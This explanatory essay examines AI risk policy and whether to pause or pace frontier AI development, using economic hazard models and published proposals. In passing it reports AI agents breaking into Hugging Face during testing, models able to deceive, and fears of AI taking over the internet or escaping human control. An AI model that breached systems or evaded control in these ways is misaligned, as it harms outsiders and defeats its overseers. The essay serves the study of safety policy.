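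Their position has since become more qualified, at least in emphasis. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think human institutions will limit how fast those abilities change society.

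The economy has so far behaved much as they predicted. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about risk, accepts this part of their case in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). They report his view that US growth has been average, unemployment is below 5%, and some jobs that looked easy to automate have gained workers and higher pay. The Center for AI Safety also found that the best agents still fail at most freelance projects.

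### Harm that does not wait for adoption

Slow adoption offers less protection against people who want to do damage. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* points out that a hostile expert could develop a weapon using a model that is highly skilled in biology and nothing else. Hackers do not need a general model either. If abilities continue to improve unevenly, the first society-wide harm will probably come from a system that is superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in the rest. The gaps in such a system would provide no safety, because the attacker would supply the missing abilities.

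Narayanan and Kapoor now say that an attacker need not go through the slow process of organisational change. In their reply to Thompson, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they base their case on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. They are fairly hopeful about computer security. Free programs have for years found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and defenders gained because they could examine their own systems more closely than outsiders could. In biology, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as any information AI can provide, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances.

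They oppose strict controls on who may have powerful models, because they estimate that freely available ones are only months behind the best. They would instead focus on resilience, the capacity to withstand attacks and recover from them. But they admit that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites in the early days of the internet, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today.

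Slow adoption is only partly reassuring, because the human and organisational delays that keep AI from transforming medicine overnight also slow a hospital's efforts to protect itself. Suppose criminals can use a new hacking ability six months after the leading companies develop it, and a hospital needs 18 months to secure its systems. The hospital is exposed for a year. Controls that held the criminals back for another three months would shorten this to nine months. That would help, but the hospital would still need to secure its systems faster.

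The 2026 break-ins happened during testing, which also counts against the original essay's view that risks come mainly from using AI products and much less from developing them. The models' common sense failed at an early stage that was meant to be harmless, and this harmed outsiders. But the damage was limited and the companies responded, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The evidence is weaker for biological weapons, because Transformer describes what a specialised model could make possible but no attack in which one was used.

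The exception for self-improving AI may matter most. Kapoor and colleagues have begun to test whether agents can do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents produced. The researchers see a growing gap between how well agents do work that computers can check and how well they do work that calls for judgement. Progress will continue to depend on people if that gap persists, but if it closes, slow adoption will provide little protection in AI research, because a company that uses its own model to build the next one has no customers to persuade and few regulators to satisfy.

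## Would it be better to finish, to carry on in part, or to pause?

This question has become practical because AI now helps to build its successor. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. A week later, *How to pace the US frontier*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, set out four ways to do this. By December, proposals ranged from a two-week wait before a company uses a new model in its own research to an immediate halt. The disagreement is mainly about how much danger safety work can remove during a delay and how much new danger builds up in that time.

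### Slower development in equations

The economist Li Gan models this trade-off in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The model follows one company between two levels of ability. At the first, AI can do all of the company's software engineering. At the second, it outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. The company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, and its AI's ability, F, climbs from 0 to 1 at the rate

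dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

Here K is the company's computing power and x is the share that goes to capability research. The term φ(F) is the productivity of that research, which grows with F because better AI is better at improving AI. The square root means four times the computing power only doubles the speed.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the hazard rate λ:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e⁻ˢ

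The first term in the brackets is the state risk of having a model of ability F in use. The second is the step risk of building a stronger model, which falls to zero during a pause. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves both terms. The chance of a catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control, is 1 − e⁻ᴴ, where H is the total hazard over the period.

A company that slows down reaches each level of ability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months there. For a short pause, the hazard removed per month is

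m × A − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still with the present model.

In Gan's main example, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months. A month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. At the start, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so a month's pause reduces total hazard by about 0.12. From about month 16 onward, the same pause adds risk, because the present model is already dangerous and little later hazard remains for the research to reduce.

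The table below shows the equations' results for longer pauses. It assumes that the pause comes at the start, that computing power does not grow during it, and that the company keeps doing its usual amount of safety research. Each column assumes that this research produces a different amount of knowledge.

| Length of pause | Chance of catastrophe if safety research works as well as Gan assumes | If it works half as well | If it produces nothing |
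|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 4 months | 63% | 69% | 75% |
| 1 year | 40% | 57% | 76% |
| 2 years | 18% | 41% | 76% |
| 4 years | 5% | 20% | 78% |

A year's pause is worth 35 percentage points in one column and slightly less than nothing in another.

Slowing down can do more harm than stopping early if nobody learns anything. Gan considers a rule that limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power, which lengthens development from 18 months to 30. If safety research is useless, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer at every level of ability, including the most dangerous ones.

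A year's pause at the start, by contrast, lowers the chance by 4.7 points even if safety research is useless, provided that computing power keeps growing. The company then has more chips when it resumes, so it passes through the dangerous levels faster. The usual worry about an overhang is that this faster progress raises the risk. The result depends on Gan's assumption that step risk rises only in proportion to speed, so a pause could raise the chance instead if rapid jumps are disproportionately dangerous.

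### Can a regulator limit both danger and delay?

Gan mainly asks whether a government can promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a deadline that keeps any level of ability from arriving more than a year late, which would let a rival overtake. In the example, the ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state risk would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. If the company spent all its computing power on safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the research would take at least 17 months in total. The company has 30 months, including the year of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, it would take longer than that, and the promises are incompatible whatever rule the government chooses.

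One way to keep both promises is to spend the first year entirely on safety, then repeat the original development schedule. Computing power quadruples during that year, so capability research then needs only an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. The plan works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. But customers get no service for 30 months, so they lose 13% of what they would have received over five years. If the government could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, a milder version would reduce that loss to 4.1%.

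Of the plans in the model, this one is the closest to finishing in the full sense, with much of the safety work done before the abilities that need it are built.

### Which inputs has anyone measured?

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every six months | Past growth in training runs, which Gan assumes will continue and extends to a company's whole supply |
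| Time at full speed, and its chance of catastrophe | 18 months, 75% | Judgements in an example by the AI Futures Project |
| Time a rival needs to catch up | 12 months | Judgement by the same group |
| Productivity of safety research | 8.3% of later hazard removed per month | Gan's fit to the group's guess that careful regulation would cut the risk to 40% |
| Division between state and step risk | Half each | Assumed |
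| Effect of better AI on research speed | Ten times faster by the end | Assumed |

Only the first row is supported by measurements. The fall from 75% to 40% after a year's pause is an input to Gan's model, so it is not evidence that such a pause would work. Gan also cites much lower estimates of the danger, including a forecasting group's 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100 and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5% to 10%.

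The main example also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms all human experts, which favours finishing quickly. The reasoning is that such an AI, if still under control, can help align its successors. But the danger could just as well continue if people complete the system's abilities without understanding its motives. Safety knowledge gained near the end would then be worth more, because it would protect people for longer.

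### Why companies don't slow down by themselves

A second paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), applies the same equations to companies in competition. A catastrophe at any one of them ruins them all, but the earlier a company finishes, the better its chance of winning a commercial prize. Each company chooses its research share to maximise

(chance that all survive) × e⁻ʳᵀ × (Π × p + B)

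where T is the month in which it finishes, r is a monthly discount rate, Π is the prize, p is its chance of winning, and B is what it will be worth anyway. Each month of lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e to the power κ, or about 1.08 in the example.

With N companies racing, none accepts another month of delay unless that month removes hazard of at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

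where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. For three companies this comes to 8.3% a month. If the companies instead set a common pace to maximise their joint profits, they would accept a month's delay that removed only 0.25%, because nobody would lose ground to a rival and each decision would take account of the whole danger.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
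|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company slows to 0.06% alone | Rivals slow to 35% | Differs by company | 57% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The rule in the last row is close to a pause, but the companies still finish because their computing power grows almost 3,000-fold in the meantime. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the same kind of rule lowers it to 3.8%.

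Gan chose κ to make companies in the model use half their computing power on capability research. The model therefore shows how strong the prize would have to be to explain that share, but not that the prize drives companies to race. Gan also leaves out the interests of customers and bystanders, and assumes that each company sets its pace once and cannot react to what the others do later.

In the model, rules that cover safety but not speed leave the chance of catastrophe high. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. If such audits led every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the companies in the model would raise the share they spend on capability research to 75%, leaving less for customers. The chance of catastrophe would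 fall only to 54%.

### Pacing without a halt

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used to see little point in slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he compares work on the alignment risks of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and act as agents, so researchers can learn far more from them. He now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his mind partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development and partly because a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face. He fears that a similar group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

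In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still opposes a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The measure that would affect speed most directly is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve later ones. A government agency could extend this period.

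Nearly every component would keep advancing under this plan. Companies could sell the new model, continue training others, buy chips, and use older models for research. The plan would slow only the progress from each new model to its successor.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that applying the wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has agreed to try would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if it continued throughout. Lifland expects that postponing a single pretraining run by six weeks while research goes on would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days.

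In the table of pauses above, a four-month delay lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63%. This probably overstates the benefit of the wait, since all four months in the table come at the start, when they help most. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". For a four-month wait to achieve that, the initial danger would have to be much lower, or safety research much more productive, than Gan assumes. Otherwise the agency would have to make the wait much longer.

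### Four kinds of limit

The AI Futures Project would begin with the simplest rule and move to better ones as auditors became ready.

| Rule | What stops | What continues | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All training and research that uses the companies' computing power | Service to customers, and people's work on running existing models more cheaply | A check that companies do not store up training data for later |
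| Minimum shares, such as 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety | Most capability research | Published safety research and a little capability research | Auditors who can see how companies use their chips |
| Only models at least nine months old in AI research | Use of the newest AI to build the next | Research by people and older models, and all other uses of new models | Auditors who can recognise AI research |
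| A limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month | Whatever assessors judge too dangerous | Whatever has a good safety case | Assessors who can estimate such risks and resist pressure |

In the simplest pause, safety researchers lose their computing power too. Gan assumes that learning then continues at half its usual speed, through study of models already in use. By the same method as the table of pauses, a year of this would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 57%. If the company instead gave its capability researchers' chips to its safety researchers, the chance would fall to 15%. How the chips are used during a pause therefore matters about as much as whether there is one. Because the two kinds of research are hard to tell apart, the AI Futures Project wants companies to publish the safety work. A company that did capability research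 and called it safety work would then be paying for results that it had to share with its competitors.

Gan compared these rules under ten assumptions about how safety research works. Minimum shares lowered the chance of catastrophe every time, by 15 to 71 points, and so did a pause that moved research chips to safety, by 21 to 68 points. Depending on the assumption, the limit on the age of models lowered the chance by as much as 36 points or raised it by as much as 12, and the limit on risk lowered it by as much as 74 or raised it by as much as 24. Both limits cause much of their delay late in development, when each extra month is most dangerous.

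In August, the AI Futures Project considered a limit on risk the best rule in principle. By December, Lifland was recommending caps on the computing power used for AI research and no longer thought risk assessments were, for now, the right way to set the pace.

### An early halt, and the risk of resuming in a worse position

Lifland would go much further than Amodei. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks the risk will become very small only after many years of slower progress. Gan's numbers support this view if one accepts the 75% starting point, since reaching 5% would then take about four years.

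The United States cannot take four years alone, because the AI Futures Project estimates its lead over China at only four to eight months. The group thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, since Chinese developers learn a lot from American models. In the group's example, even careful regulation that kept the United States ahead of China would leave about a 40% chance of catastrophe. The early halt is therefore mainly an attempt to get China to join a longer one. If China refused, Lifland would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

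The obvious objection to pausing is that a country that pauses now may lose its lead before AI becomes more dangerous, when a few months of caution would do more good. Its companies would then have to hurry through the part of development where haste does the most harm.

The AI Futures Project replies that a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it. American companies cannot yet keep out a determined state's spies, so China might obtain a very capable model soon after they built it. If the companies improved their security during the pause and gave China less to copy, their lead might be larger when it mattered. An early national pause is therefore likely to lower risk if China also slows down, or if security improves faster than China catches up. If neither happens, the objection is right.

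### Can one side's restraint lead to another's?

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) that people often misdescribe the race to build superintelligence. In his example with two countries, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes.

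If its rival is rushing, a country does better to rush too. But if the rival is going slowly, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. If extinction is worth nothing, going slowly is then better as long as the resulting shared world is worth more than about 56% (0.5 ÷ 0.9) of one that the country leads. In that case, each country does best to match the other, and one that assumes its rival will race can cause the race it fears. Carlsmith accepts that this reasoning fails if one side does not believe in the danger and will rush regardless.

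Companies in Gan's second model are in a worse situation than these countries, because each would gain by speeding up even if all the others kept to the common pace. A voluntary pledge would therefore collapse. Carlsmith is accordingly more hopeful about regulation within a country than about agreements between countries. He wants governments to be able to halt development while alignment research continues, if the evidence shows that a halt is necessary, but he does not call for an immediate stop. A halt would require some way to limit algorithmic progress, because better algorithms make any uncontrolled computing power more dangerous.

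The alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks a single company could still do some good by pausing alone. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a leading company stop its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, and move the staff to alignment and products. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is far easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else. If other companies did not follow, it would resume training.

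Irving's proposal depends on a conditional offer, which the companies in Gan's analysis cannot make or answer. Gan's finding that one company's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule does may therefore not apply to it. For the proposal to work, rivals must be able to verify the pause and prefer a slower race, and the company must be willing to judge from ambiguous evidence whether they are joining in. Irving admits that companies seldom act on such evidence. OpenAI paused its own training after the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), but that was a response to an accident, not an offer to competitors.

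### Stopping now or when AI is stronger

Some people who favour a pause would rather have it later. In a comment on an online forum, Davidson prefers an international pause in two years to one today, because by then AI could do much of the work the pause is for. He guesses this might make the time spent paused ten times as valuable. He adds that arguing over the exact date could do harm if it makes any pause less likely. An older essay, *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues that a halt might gain little if it leaves alignment researchers with only weak models. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had no general system to study and produced mostly theory.

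Gan tested when a year's pause does the most good. The best time is the very start if safety research stays equally productive throughout, or if its productivity triples by the end and early lessons still apply to later models. The best time moves to month 9 of 18 only if productivity triples and half of what researchers learn goes out of date. Even then, waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%. Gan did not report a case as extreme as Davidson's guess of a tenfold increase.

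The case for a late pause is therefore weaker if researchers can already learn lasting lessons from today's models, as Amodei believes, and stronger if the next kind of AI will be so different that most of those lessons won't apply.

The blogger Scott Alexander also wants to keep open a plan based on a late pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, notes that Alexander still supports a global pause but opposes a campaign centred on persuading companies to stop unilaterally. Under "plan C", the more careful companies would build very powerful AI as far ahead of their rivals as possible, use the lead to make it safe, and release it just before the others caught up.

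Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C is in practice the same as racing to dominate, since both plans assume that the right people must get there first. Plan C also puts the abilities before the safety work and leaves a fixed, probably short, time for that work to catch up. In Gan's main example, a pause that begins in the last two months of development makes matters worse. The plan could still lower risk if the strongest AI were safe enough to use for alignment research and much better at it, and if the company stopped once it was ahead.

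### The cost of never finishing

The pseudonymous writer wolajacy thinks a pause could mean that superintelligence is never built. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) attributes much of AI's rapid progress to growing investment, which depends on momentum and market sentiment. A pause would frighten investors, and progress would then depend on the slow improvement of chips. In wolajacy's view, never building superintelligence is worse than a moderate risk of extinction, because without it everyone now alive will die anyway.

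Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a permanent stop is unlikely because people won't forget about something so valuable. She compares worrying about a permanent stop to being on fire and refusing to be put out in case you can never get warm again.

Suppose that never building superintelligence is as bad as a catastrophe, and that a pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 20%. The pause is then worthwhile unless the chance that development never restarts is above 25%. If the pause only cuts the risk from 10% to 5%, a chance of about 5% that development never restarts is enough to cancel the benefit. Wolajacy's argument is therefore much stronger for people who think the danger is already small.

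A temporary delay also has a downside, and its size depends on whose interests count. Nick Bostrom's 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence: Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, focuses on people who are already alive, for whom a delay may mean dying before a cure arrives. Roughly 60 million people die each year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. If safe superintelligence would have saved nearly all of them, a year's delay has to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points to save lives on balance. Someone who also counts possible future generations would accept the delay for a far smaller reduction in that risk.

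A year's pause easily passes the stricter test in Gan's example. Even if the chance of catastrophe at full speed were only 5%, the same proportional cut in hazard would be worth about three points. Concern for people alive today therefore justifies finishing at once only if one also believes that safety research achieves much less than Gan assumes, or that the danger is very small. In Bostrom's multiphase model, according to Gan, a later pause can be worth more than an early one. He also lists an overhang of computing power among the ways a pause can backfire.

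### When should development restart?

A pause can end on a set date or when some condition is met. With a set date, everyone knows how long the delay will be, but the danger at the end depends on how much researchers have learned. If the pause instead lasts until the hazard falls below a ceiling, its length depends on how quickly researchers learn. In Gan's example, such a pause delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A country with a one-year lead could wait 25 or 52 months only if its rivals were waiting too.

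The proposals differ on when work would resume. Irving's company would restart if its competitors kept going. The AI Futures Project describes its pause as a stopgap until auditors can enforce one of the other rules. Research would then resume under a limit. Lifland's preferred international halt would last until people knew with high confidence how to build dangerous AI safely.

Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which only halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. An international body probably could not approve a new system without seeing its algorithms, and countries would hesitate to share these with their rivals. But a treaty with no way to approve new systems gives every member a reason to leave as soon as it believes it has solved the safety problem.

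A long agreement could also break down suddenly, with large stocks of unused chips on every side. The AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" for this reason. Carlsmith mentions a similar idea, in which countries build their data centres so that other countries could attack them if cooperation failed. This might discourage countries from leaving the agreement early, but it would also make a false accusation of cheating very dangerous.

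Before development could restart in an orderly way, assessors would need to know how much hazard the safety work had removed and whether the same methods would protect people from the next, stronger model. Gan points out that nobody has yet measured the productivity of safety research in this way. Until someone does, governments will have to rely mostly on how well existing models behave to judge whether a pause has lasted long enough.
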